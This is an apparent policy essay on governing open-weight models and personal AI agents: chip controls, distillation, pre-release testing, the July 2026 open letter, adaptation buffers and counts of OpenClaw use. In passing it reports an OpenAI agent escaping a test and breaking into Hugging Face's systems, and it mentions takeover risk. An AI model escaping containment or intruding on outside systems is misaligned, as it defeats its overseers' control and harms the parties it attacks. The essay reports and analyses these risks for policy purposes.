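Alexander admits that this has a weakness, because attacks are so rare and AI improves so quickly that perhaps nobody will attempt one in the interval. But he thinks it more likely that AI will make attacks more frequent and more deadly, and that hacking alone will get people's attention.

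Dickson also accepts that a catastrophe could make a ban politically possible, so he and Alexander disagree partly about how much harm that would take and partly about what a ban could achieve by then. Governments could stop new releases by acting against a few developers, but people would still have the models that had done the damage. Taking those away would require the searches and penalties that Dickson fears.

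## The view that control should move to chips, training and model release

Dickson's dilemma begins once dangerous weights are public. Some researchers and company leaders want governments to act earlier, when a developer buys thousands of specialized chips, does a very large training run or decides whether to publish the weights. Few organizations can take these steps, and the steps are hard to hide. Each is therefore a chokepoint, where one party can stop or slow many agents at once.

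The chip industry is the most concentrated of all. Gomes notes in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) that frontier chips depend essentially on Nvidia for design and on Taiwan's TSMC for manufacturing. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's computing power in large AI clusters, and China has about 15%.

These controls would affect how capable a model the owner of an OpenClaw agent can download next year or rent from a hosting company, but not an agent that already runs on downloaded weights. They matter less for agents that use a lab's closed model, because the lab can already cut off their access.

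Amodei's long essay of January 2026 left out open-weight models, but he addressed them that July in Anthropic's official statement on the subject. He opposes a ban on American businesses using Chinese open-weight models, because the actors he fears are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He supports limits on chip exports, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory testing before release.

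### Limits on chip exports

Models generally become more capable as developers use more computing power to train them. China can make only a limited number of advanced chips, so Amodei argues that it can't build more powerful models than the United States without American chips. He mainly fears that an authoritarian government will use superior AI for war or repression, which it could do whether or not the weights are public. He expects chip limits to reduce misuse only indirectly, by holding back developers whom American law can't reach.

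In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want governments to treat AI chips like enriched uranium by licensing sales and checking where the chips are. Both are scarce and hard to make. But a developer can hand out unlimited copies of a model after training it once, while every bomb needs its own uranium. Chip limits therefore have to take effect before training is finished.

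Smugglers already get around export controls. By December 2025, Gomes reports, the US Department of Justice had broken up a network that used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips in about eight months. A location check could show that a chip is in the wrong country, but not what it is computing. Developers can also rent computers abroad or use larger numbers of weaker chips. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 despite severe export restrictions.

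Governments themselves also loosen the limits. The United States introduced caps on computing power for individual countries in January 2025 and withdrew them in May. In August it agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell certain chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue.

Gomes would build the controls into the chips. He draws on FlexHEG, a design that adds a tamper-proof casing and a processor that checks whether the chip is following agreed rules. He proposes three rules to start with:

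- Chips would keep a signed record of every training run above a certain size.
- The most capable models would run only on registered installations, which would prevent unauthorized copies.
- Each chip would have to prove periodically that it was following the rules, and would lose some of its capability if it missed the deadline.

A chip could check its license without an internet connection, so the scheme could include machines kept offline. Older chips are a bigger difficulty, because they would keep working for years without any of these controls. Gomes replies that rules for new chips would cover a growing share of the total, much as governments phased out leaded gasoline over several years. This reply works well for frontier training, where developers want the newest chips, but poorly for running a model, because older chips can do that and an attacker would choose them. Registered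 installations also could not contain a model whose weights somebody had already published in ordinary form.

Unlike Hendrycks and colleagues, Gomes sees hardware controls as an alternative to restricting open-weight models. He argues that restrictions without a supervised alternative push people toward hidden or foreign services. He cites a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69% of organizations knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. The survey suggests that people ignore workplace bans, but it is weak evidence of what would happen if a law stopped developers from publishing a model.

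### Many agents or one answer

Governments could also try to limit the computing power available for running models. How well that works depends on how much computing power a user needs.

Suppose that one data center chip produces 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second and an agent uses 50. The chip can then serve 20 agents, so a fleet of a million agents needs 50,000 chips. Someone who wants one dangerous answer might need 100,000 tokens, including the model's reasoning and several follow-up questions. That takes a twentieth of a chip for 33 minutes. The table compares the fleet with the single answer, assuming that a chip rents for $3 an hour.

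| | A million agents for one hour | One person's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 50,000 chips | One-twentieth of a chip for 33 minutes |
| Cost at $3 per chip-hour | $150,000 | 8 cents |
| Cost if the price rises tenfold | $1.5 million | 83 cents |

If governments removed 90% of these chips, at most 100,000 of the million agents could keep running. The person would still get the answer but would pay 75 cents more. The numbers are illustrative, but the gap between the two cases is so large that more realistic numbers would not close it.

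The strongest open-weight models don't fit on a home computer, which puts a hard limit on what a single user can run there. But compressed versions of smaller models do fit, and the cost of a given level of performance is falling quickly. Gomes cites estimates by Epoch AI that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. At 40-fold a year, which was typical of mid-range tasks, falling prices would cancel out a tenfold increase in cost in less than eight months.

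Limits on running models can hinder a fraud campaign that needs thousands of agents but barely hinder someone with a few questions about a virus. To stop that person, governments would have to influence training and release, which determine whether the public can get a model that can answer those questions.

### Action against distillation

A developer short of chips can partly compensate by distilling a lab's closed model, which takes a great many requests. Amodei thinks this can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier, though not past it. If he is right, preventing distillation would lengthen the lead that lab-centered plans depend on.

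The labs can take the first steps against distillation themselves, since the requests go to their own servers. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, describes measures that Anthropic adopted in October 2026 after reporting industrial-scale distillation attempts. One measure stops customers from altering a conversation's history, which makes it harder to extract the model's step-by-step reasoning.

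Governments can also impose penalties. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House's science and technology office, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's leading model to train Kimi K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). The same month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States could sanction Chinese companies found to have stolen intellectual property this way.

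Distillation is hard to distinguish from ordinary use. A student and a competitor may ask for the same worked solution to a programming problem, and the competitor can spread its requests over many accounts. A lab that blocks too much loses honest customers. Developers can also distill a strong open-weight model on their own machines, where there is no account to close. Sanctions imposed after a release may deter the next developer, but they don't remove the weights from circulation.

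Anthropic also has a commercial reason to want this protection, so independent evidence of how much distillation shortens the lag would help. The American government has acted inconsistently. In September 2026 Reuters reported that a US government website used a model from Alibaba to search proposed regulations, although the FBI had accused Alibaba of copying Anthropic's technology (AsiaOne, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, 2026).

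### Testing before release

Of these measures, testing could most directly stop someone seeking the answer to one dangerous question, because it can keep a model that would answer it from becoming public. Amodei wants mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyberattack skills, biological dangers and alignment. Weaker models from startups and universities would be exempt. He would judge whether an open model is too dangerous by its test results rather than have rules assume that it is. Hendrycks and colleagues are firmer about one case, saying developers should not release the weights of a model with the skills of an expert virologist.

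Özcan and colleagues suggest that most models could remain fully open after testing. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but was valuable to science, the developer could restrict downloads to vetted researchers, as the medical database UK Biobank does with its data. Others could run experiments on the model in a sandbox, an environment that doesn't let them download the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any kind of open release.

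They also give an example of what happens without common tests. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might pose a high risk of helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. By that July an updated version of DeepSeek's R1, which anyone could download, scored higher than Opus 4 on combined capability benchmarks. R1 may still have been less dangerous, because general benchmarks don't measure whether a model can help people make weapons, but no common standard required DeepSeek to test for this.

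Experts who study the same danger may disagree about where to set a threshold. Özcan and colleagues compare two reports on AI and biology. The US National Academies of Sciences found that specialized design tools couldn't yet produce a pandemic pathogen on their own. The RAND Corporation, a research organization, warned that general language models were rapidly approaching expert performance. Both agreed that making a biological weapon still took considerable expertise, but a regulator who read only the National Academies report would have felt much less urgency.

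A test also measures a model only as it is that day, before any cheap upgrade like the one that improved Llama 3. Testers can fine-tune a model as an attacker might, but they can't try techniques that nobody has invented yet. Regulators have good reason to demand a wider safety margin for open-weight models, because nobody can recall the weights if a test misses something.

Restricted downloads can fail too: the first Llama model leaked. License terms are no substitute, because a developer can seldom enforce them once the model file is public. Meta's license prohibited military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models anyway.

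### What governments have done

The United States came closest to restricting Chinese open-weight models in July 2026. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had just approached the performance of leading American models at a fraction of the cost. In 2025, the Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese labs on its Entity List, which would have required Americans to get a license to use their technology. Officials now also considered cybersecurity warnings and limits on government purchases, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026).

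Many technology companies signed the letter against restrictions, though Anthropic did not. Critics also suspected the closed labs' motives. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warned of regulatory capture, in which large companies use safety rules to keep competitors out. This objection applies to testing as well as to bans, because a large company can pay for tests more easily than a small one. Amodei's exemption for weaker models would remove most of that burden, but not for a small company that trains a very capable model.

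No ban followed. Zhou found that by mid-October the government had neither added the Chinese open-weight developers to the Entity List over distillation nor adopted a comprehensive policy on it. In November it was considering a milder rule that would make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models. AsiaOne named Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen in customer service, as one company the rule would cover. Disclosure might embarrass such companies into switching, but it would not affect someone who downloads Qwen to run an agent at home.

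The government has gone further with closed models. An executive order of June 2026 lets it examine certain models in the 30 days before their release. In August it showed companies a framework for voluntary testing of closed American models with the most advanced cyberattack abilities. The framework left out American open-weight models, though officials might include them later if their capabilities jumped, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), which relied on American press reports. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the government had also begun to decide which organizations could use the newest closed models, although a White House official denied that it approves releases. These priorities are odd from a safety standpoint, because the framework starts with the models that a developer can still withdraw.

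Six members of the U.S. House of Representatives introduced a broader bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in July. It would require a developer to publish a report on any new model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The report would include the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk and would be due by the time the model is released. The bill's definition of deployment includes letting others copy and modify a model, which fits open-weight releases well. A developer that first sold access to a model and later published its weights would have to report again if that change called for a new risk assessment.

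The largest developers would also have to hire licensed outside assessors, who would report at least every six months. The bill's sponsors want a single national standard in place of differing state laws, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026).

The reporting duty would make an open release more visible, but it wouldn't require the model to pass a test first. The threshold could also miss dangerous models, since distillation and better training methods can produce them with less computing power. The bill would let officials raise the threshold but not lower it.

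In early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action on the bill since it went to two House committees in July. One of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, called for a committee session in September to amend it and vote on it. He wanted to add rules on containing models after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, according to Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. Another bill, which directs the Commerce Department to promote American open models, passed a House subcommittee on September 1, according to the Office of Rep. Gabe Evans' *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026).

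The European Union's AI Act, which is already binding, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American bill's threshold. Developers of such models have the heaviest duties. A voluntary code published in July 2025 helps developers comply. It recommends safety measures before the release of any general-purpose model, open or closed. According to the code, developers can hardly monitor an open-weight model after release, so it emphasizes safeguards and documentation beforehand. Özcan and colleagues still worried that regulators might examine closed models rigorously and let equally capable open ones through with little oversight.

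Gomes points out two gaps in the European rules. Many models that run on a home computer fall below the 10²⁵ threshold. A person who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the change is significant, and removing safeguards takes too little computing power to count as significant.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI services apply to both open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues found that, as of mid-2025, the rules dealt mainly with content, intellectual property and users' rights, and less with tests for dangerous abilities. China may still restrict open releases, for instance if it comes to see its best models as strategic assets.

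### Whether the rules have to be global

Dickson objects that a national ban would lead developers to move abroad, and the same objection applies to national rules on release. Amodei concedes that testing, too, would have to be global to be effective, and writes that "even the CCP" (the Chinese Communist Party) "would need to be on board".

The other two measures need less agreement. Export limits require cooperation from the few countries that make advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, but not from the country that wants to buy them. A lab can act against distillation on its own, though a developer may instead distill the models of another lab with weaker defenses.

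Testing requires the consent of every government whose companies can train a model near the frontier. There are few such governments, and the United States and China matter most. An agreement between them would be difficult, but much easier to reach than the worldwide ban on possessing models that Dickson describes.

One country's rules can achieve little on their own if its developers are behind those in other countries. Suppose the United States blocks the release of an American open-weight model that can help make a virus, but a Chinese developer has already published one that is just as capable. An attacker would download the Chinese model instead. Blocking the American model would protect people only if it would otherwise have come out first, and only until another developer caught up.

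China does have reasons to take part. A pandemic virus would kill people there too, and Amodei thinks this could make limited cooperation on biological weapons possible. Hendrycks and colleagues also expect rival states to cooperate in keeping the most dangerous capabilities from terrorists. Each side would still want proof that the other was complying. Gomes suggests an international body with a role like that of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Chips that follow the FlexHEG design could prove the size of a training run without revealing the model.

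But chip limits could make an agreement on testing harder to reach. Amodei asks China to accept common tests while the United States denies it chips and acts against its companies for distillation. The Chinese embassy in Washington has already accused the United States of politicizing trade and technology. Gomes would instead sell chips more widely if they contained the monitoring hardware, which would give buyers a reason to accept it. Wider sales would reduce the American lead in computing power, which Amodei's export limits are meant to protect.

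## The view that openness and stronger defenses are the better protection

Limits on chips, distillation and model release all aim to keep dangerous models from spreading. Many companies and some researchers think other aims matter more. Supporters of open models argue that wide access protects people because it stops a few companies or governments from controlling AI and gives defenders the same tools as attackers. Some policy researchers are less enthusiastic about open models but think nobody can hold them back for long. They want governments and companies to strengthen the likely targets of a dangerous ability before it spreads.

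The arguments for openness and for stronger defenses often appear together, but they can conflict. Releasing a model early helps defenders who have no access to a lab's best model, but it also leaves everyone less time to prepare.

### The open letter of July 2026

On July 24, 2026, a week after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, companies led by Nvidia and Microsoft published an open letter in defense of open weights. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, counted 25 signatories that day, including Meta, IBM, Mistral and Hugging Face. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not signed, and Constantin noted that these sellers of closed models would gain most from a crackdown. OpenAI had signed by the next day, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*. By August 3, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026)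 listed more than 270 signatories, including Google, Amazon and OpenClaw, but not Anthropic.

The signatories concede that a developer loses control of weights after releasing them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they deny that closed models are the safe alternative, because intruders can breach them, customers can misuse them, and they can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect. If everyone relies on a few closed models, each becomes a single point of failure. The signatories want the government to give startups and researchers more access to computing power, pay for shared data and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions".

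Many of the signers would profit from these policies. Shepard (2026) pointed out in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that open models could increase the use of AI worldwide, and so the sales of Nvidia's chips. According to Nathan Lambert (2026) in *Interconnects*, Nvidia also prefers many customers to a few giants that might design their own chips. Lambert builds open models, and his own company signed the letter, as did Together AI and Fireworks AI, which rent out open-weight models. Sales explain less well why OpenAI and Google signed, but the letter didn't commit them to anything. Not signing also fit Anthropic's commercial interests, so motives don't show which side is right.

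### Openness as a check on power

In *Open Language Models* (2026), a lecture given at Harvard in October, Lambert listed four reasons why people want open models: business advantage, scientific progress, freedom, and fear of concentrated power. He argues for openness mainly on scientific grounds. The fear of concentrated power is the most direct challenge to lab-centered plans, and Lambert asked how anyone can trust one group to govern the technology safely.

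People can share this fear and still take the dangers seriously. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, accepts that AI could help people carry out cyberattacks and develop biological weapons. But he calls centralized access one of the "least examined assumptions in the AI debate", because it lets a few private companies decide who can work at the frontier. He wants a research commons with enough resources to compete with the labs, though he doesn't support openness regardless of the risks.

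Two events in June 2026 showed how a government or a developer can restrict the use of a closed model. The better known is the government order that cut off every customer's access to Fable 5. A few days earlier, users had learned that Anthropic was secretly switching some of them to a weaker model when Fable 5's filters flagged possible distillation, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*. After researchers protested, Anthropic apologized and made the switch visible on June 11.

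How well an agent's owner can avoid such treatment depends on where the model runs. Nobody can secretly replace a model on the owner's hardware. A hosting company could replace a model it rents out, but a suspicious customer can compare the model's answers with those from another host that offers the same weights. The user of a closed model has no second source for this comparison.

Raffi Krikorian, the chief technology officer of Mozilla, thinks advocates of control overrate the power to withdraw access. In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (2026), he argues that this power comes from a lab's contract with its customers and so applies only to those customers. He adds that the people Amodei fears were never customers. That claim is too strong, because Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a hacker who broke into at least 14 companies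 with the help of Claude and GPT-5.2.

Krikorian also thinks that power is moving from the model to the harness, the software around it. One developer can build a telephone scam and another a nurse's advice line on the same open model by using different harnesses. He advises developers to use open harnesses, store an agent's memory in portable files, and keep an open model ready as a replacement. OpenClaw already offers the first two, even to people who run it on Claude. Mozilla has a financial interest here too, because it plans to earn money from its own harness, according to Open Source For You.

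Some benefits of owning a model depend little on whether it is among the most capable. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. The broadcaster's license keeps the recordings with the communities that provided them. A rule that restricted only the most capable models would not affect such projects.

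Open weights also spread power less widely than the number of users suggests, since few organizations can train a strong model. In August 2026, eight of the ten most heavily used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, had open weights. Chinese companies had built seven of the eight, by Mozilla's count. Krikorian called this a concentration risk in an interview for Artifacts' *Open it up*, and he said the same of American dominance of closed models. A Chinese developer can't take back a downloaded model, but it can keep the next one closed. It can also use a license to keep some control over hosted models. Lambert notes that Kimi K3's license requires hosting services with revenue above $20 million to make a separate agreement with Moonshot.

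An older model also gives little protection against someone who has a much better one. If a government tried to seize power with the strongest AI and several data centers, opponents with older models would still be weaker. Widely shared models protect people much better from a company's everyday power over its customers than from a takeover.

### Whether defenders gain from the same tools

The letter's main safety argument is that defenders need models comparable to those of attackers. In July 2026, for example, after an OpenAI agent had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face's systems, the company's staff tried to use commercial frontier models to analyze the attack, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on their own machines, as Aspen Digital recounts. Investigators and intruders may ask about the same malicious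 code, so a filter meant to stop intruders can easily block investigators too.

A lab can reduce this problem by lifting its filters for defenders it has checked. Anthropic expanded such access in October, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). But then the lab decides who counts as a defender, and a company that hasn't applied in advance may have to wait for approval during an attack. An open-weight model avoids both difficulties because anyone can run it without approval, which also helps attackers.

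Experience with earlier security tools suggests that defenders can gain an advantage over attackers. Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor, also a senior fellow at Mozilla, and Arvind Narayanan make this case in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. For years, anyone has been able to download programs that find software flaws on a scale no human can match. Defenders made good use of them because they had fuller access to their own systems than attackers did. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that such transitions can be painful. In the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites.

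The letter's comparison with open-source software is less convincing when it comes to inspection. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open model releases and found that none included the training-data information that the standard definition of open source requires. Researchers can test these models and study their weights, but they can't fully check what the models learned from. Repairs also spread differently, because most copies of Firefox update themselves when Mozilla fixes a flaw, whereas an attacker can keep using an old model after its developer publishes a safer one.

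### Adaptation buffers

In her 2025 post *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, agrees with much of the case for controlling access. She thinks AI may soon make terrible attacks easier, some people will attempt them, and society isn't ready. She criticizes supporters of open source who show that restrictions would fail but don't address the remaining danger. But she rejects the plan of Hendrycks and colleagues to keep dangerous models from terrorists indefinitely.

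Toner objects that the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls quickly, even though the best model of the day costs more to train each year. A government can follow the frontier by watching a few very large developers, but to keep everyone from a model able to help a novice engineer smallpox, it has to watch more developers every year, and eventually people with a good gaming computer. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium. Inspectors would start with enrichment plants and end up investigating anyone with a large plot of land, because soil naturally contains traces of uranium.

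Toner proposes treating the gap between frontier models and widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Governments and labs can lengthen the buffer by delaying the wide release of an ability, or by forecasting it early enough that preparation begins before any model has it. She therefore welcomes the fact that open models trail closed ones by months, and she wants labs to keep testing how much their models help people make biological weapons.

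Other researchers had already argued for this kind of preparation. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) assume that an AI capability has already spread to some extent and consider how to reduce the harm it does. They call this adaptation and want it to accompany controls on development, which they expect to become less workable as the number of developers grows.

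In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", Kapoor and Narayanan propose resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it, as one of the main defenses against misuse. In a later essay, they call nonproliferation brittle because, if it were the main defense, a single discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat it and catch society unprepared. They can still accept limits on chip exports, and they think voluntary tests before release might give defenders more time.

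### Patching software before the attack tool spreads

Project Glasswing is an example of an adaptation buffer. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic gave selected organizations access to Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking skills, so that they could repair important software before criminals had anything similar. According to Just Security, the project included 11 founding partners, among them Apple, Google and Microsoft, and 40 other organizations.

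When a model reports a possible flaw, no one is safer until a person confirms that it is real, the software's maintainers write a fix, known as a patch, and users install it. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count for the open-source software it has examined. Openwall (2026), a mailing list for security specialists, preserved the count from May, which can be compared with the current one.

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
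|---|---|---|
| Projects with reported flaws | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

Between those dates Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day, and maintainers patched about three. Reported but unpatched flaws nearly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. If open-weight models trail by the four to seven months that AISI measured on cyberattack tasks, they would have matched Mythos Preview between August and early November. By the end of that period, maintainers had patched one in eight of the reported flaws.

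The situation may be better than this. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that partners also repair their own products, and that outsiders can't count those fixes. Many reports are recent, and some aren't worth acting on. Maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports because they described no vulnerability, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. However, VulnCheck's count of 217 fixes is too low. KIberblick traced the difference to flaws that Anthropic's detailed list didn't mark as fixed, even though maintainers had published fixes for them.

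These counts suggest that checking and fixing flaws is now harder than finding them. Anthropic calls human checking the rate-limiting step, and by May several maintainers had asked the company to slow down. Giving defenders another model that finds flaws, open or closed, would add to the backlog of reports unless someone also pays people to check them and write patches.

Users then have to install the patch, and publishing it also helps attackers, who can compare the old code with the new. According to Anthropic, researchers customarily wait about 45 days after a patch appears before they publish the details. Aspen Digital cites data showing that, on average, attackers exploit a flaw less than a day after it becomes public. For flaws that the American government lists as already under attack, the median time to a complete fix is 43 days. An organization that took that long to fix a flaw,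 and was attacked that quickly, would be exposed for about six weeks.

Firefox is much easier to protect than a small hospital or a town's water company. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, report that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the browser in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated highly severe. Mozilla employs engineers to handle such reports and can send fixes to users automatically. A small hospital or water company may have no security staff and may run equipment that it can't easily switch off for an update. Chatham House expects cyber defense to need years to catch up with AI (*In the face of growing AI cyber threats*, 2026), so a buffer of several months will mostly protect organizations that were already well run.

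Uren still considers stronger security the only sensible policy. He expects everyone will eventually be able to run a model as good as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer, and he calls trying to keep such models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle".

### Early harms and political influence

Kapoor and Narayanan say governments have not invested enough in resilience because ordinary policymaking is difficult, especially in the United States. Congress has to provide money, agencies have to cooperate, and thousands of schools, hospitals and utilities have to change how they work. A president can restrict a few AI companies with far less help. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* calls on Congress to fund open-source developers, small businesses and local utilities, which shows how many groups a serious program would have to reach.

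Scott Alexander's *Open Questions On Open Weights* suggests a gloomier reason. He thinks governments rarely prepare for a disaster but react strongly to a small one, so people who campaign for AI safety should spend their influence on prevention only where waiting for the first harm would be too late.

AI takeover meets that condition, since a clever AI would give no warning and research on aligning it could take years. Criminal hacking doesn't, because society would survive the first serious damage. Alexander thinks a campaign against open weights today would use up all the safety movement's goodwill and still fail. He thinks advocates should state their predictions honestly and save their effort for preventing takeover. He also sympathizes with the desire to own one's AI and thinks supporters of open weights deserve a chance to prove him wrong about the consequences.

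His view of politics is a problem for Toner's plan, which needs people to prepare before the harm arrives. If governments act only afterward, they will waste much of the buffer. The problem is much worse for rare attacks that might be enormous than for cyberattacks, because small cyberattacks happen all the time and each can prompt a hospital or a legislature to spend money on defense.

Alexander himself gives a counterexample of this kind, a biological attack that nobody attempts until AI has made it devastating. Suppose attempts happen at random, once every two years on average, and AI takes one year to go from doubling their effectiveness to multiplying it a thousandfold. The chance that no attempt occurs during that year to serve as a warning is e^(−0.5), or about 61%. If AI also raised the rate to four attempts a year, the chance would fall to e^(−4), or about 2%. Alexander replies that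 AI will also make attempts more frequent, but this answers the counterexample only if they become much more frequent before they become much more deadly.

Officials would also have to learn that AI had helped the attacker. A lab or hosting company may have records of the requests, but if the model ran on the attacker's own computer, investigators would have to find that machine with its records intact. A small attack could therefore happen without officials getting the warning that Alexander counts on.

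### Biological weapons as the hard case

Wide access helps defenders most when the tool that finds a weakness also helps to repair it. This is nearly the case for software, where one patch can protect millions of machines at almost no extra cost. Defending against a new biological virus is harder, because a vaccine has to reach billions of people even if a model helps design it quickly. The open letter's account of how open models help defenders covers only cybersecurity. Krikorian may well be right that a ban wouldn't stop bad actors, but that wouldn't protect anyone from a virus.

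Kapoor and Narayanan point out that making a weapon takes not only information but also materials, specialized equipment and practical skill that is hard to put into words. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen their orders. Governments can track dangerous materials and, to find gaps, ask trusted experts to attempt an attack with AI's help. Toner also lists better disease detection, stockpiles of protective equipment, and drugs that work against many different viruses. These resilience measures, like a software patch, work regardless of how the attacker ran the model.

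These defenses take very different amounts of time to put in place. A government could stockpile masks within months, but a universal flu vaccine is still a research problem. Toner wrote in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that can help novices make known pathogens, so the slowest measures on her list may well arrive after it ends. An attacker could also get around screening by finding one supplier that doesn't do it. Masks and early detection would then limit the deaths but couldn't prevent the attack.

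Toner acknowledges that adaptation may not be enough. If AI advances so fast that several new dangers arrive within a few years, she doesn't "particularly like our chances". A sudden upgrade to models already public would leave no buffer for adapting. She limits her argument to misuse, because people have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools but none with machines more capable than themselves.

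In biology, Toner's plan needs some of the delay that supporters of nonproliferation want. She accepts limited attempts to delay the spread of a particular ability, and she has found that many people who speak of nonproliferation really want to hold back open releases for a year or two so that defenders can prepare. Amodei's proposed tests before release could provide such a delay, but it would achieve little unless someone used it to improve screening and vaccine production. Kapoor and Narayanan are warier of restrictions on release. They expect each new technology to bring demands for more government control, and they want anyone who proposes such limits to state in advance where they would stop.

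## How many agents individuals run, and on whose models

How much these disagreements matter depends on how many agents individuals run and whose models they use. If nearly all the agents run on closed models, the labs can still stop nearly all of them. If most run on open-weight models, stopping them depends more on hosting companies and owners.

OpenClaw's maintainers publish no count of its users. An installation checks for updates about once a day, but the request doesn't identify the installation or its owner, and it lists the owner's model services only if the owner has agreed. OpenClaw's telemetry notice describes an anonymous count that the maintainers had not yet switched on, and says it would measure installations, "not people or engagement". *OpenClaw Foundation*, a profile by Amplifying, which tracks coding agents, found no public trace of OpenClaw agents' work to count, because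 the agents work through their owners' accounts. The remaining measures are indirect, and some are nearly worthless.

### Stars and downloads

The most quoted measure, OpenClaw's star count on GitHub, is one of the weakest. GitHub hosts the project's code and lets people star it, much as they might like a post. Anyone can star it without installing it, and someone who tries it and then deletes it will probably leave the star in place. Willison (2026) reported 196,000 stars on February 15, less than three months after the first code appeared, and GitHub put the total at about 388,000 by August 26. OpenClaw therefore gained about 2,400 stars a day up to mid-February and about 1,000 a day after that.

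AutoGPT, the free program behind ChaosGPT, drew similar attention earlier. It passed 100,000 GitHub stars within weeks of its release in March 2023, although it often got stuck repeating the same steps. It still has maintainers, one of whom wrote for GitHub's blog this year about contributions from AI. But neither the stars nor the project's survival shows how many people kept using it after that spring, so AutoGPT is a reason to distrust stars as a measure of use and weak evidence about whether OpenClaw will last.

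Downloads are a closer measure of use, but automated systems download software too. MindStudio, which sells software for building agents, reports that OpenClaw's weekly downloads fell to a low of around 835,000 in May and later peaked at 4.7 million. The OpenClaw Foundation announced this summer that "4.5 million new claws" were "being born every week". That figure is so close to the peak in downloads that the foundation may have counted each download as a new agent.

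Amplifying's *npm downloads* explains that downloads shouldn't be read as a count of users, because a company's automated testing system can download the same package thousands of times. Downloads of OpenAI's coding agent Codex jumped from about 1 million a day to between 13 and 46 million a day for one week in spring 2026, then immediately fell back. Amplifying treats downloads as a rough guide to demand for installations and doesn't try to convert them into users.

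Counts of people who did more than download the program are smaller. According to The AI Corner, Steinberger said that more than 18,000 people had reported a problem or proposed a change to the code in eight months. They had submitted over 111,000 reports and proposals, but that figure is a weaker measure of how many people took part because some contributors used software that submitted hundreds at once.

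*OpenClaw stats don't add up*, a post on the forum Hacker News, noted that OpenClaw had 247,000 stars at the time, but its most popular skill (an add-on that teaches an agent a task) had only 35,000 installations. The true number of installations was probably higher because, according to OpenClaw's *Telemetry*, the skill directory counts only people who have logged in and run a particular command.

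### Moltbook's 1.5 million agents

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, claimed 1.5 million agents as users five days after the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht began work on it in late January 2026, according to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*. Some coverage accepted the claim. *Agents Unleashed*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that OpenClaw users had directed over a million agents to open accounts.

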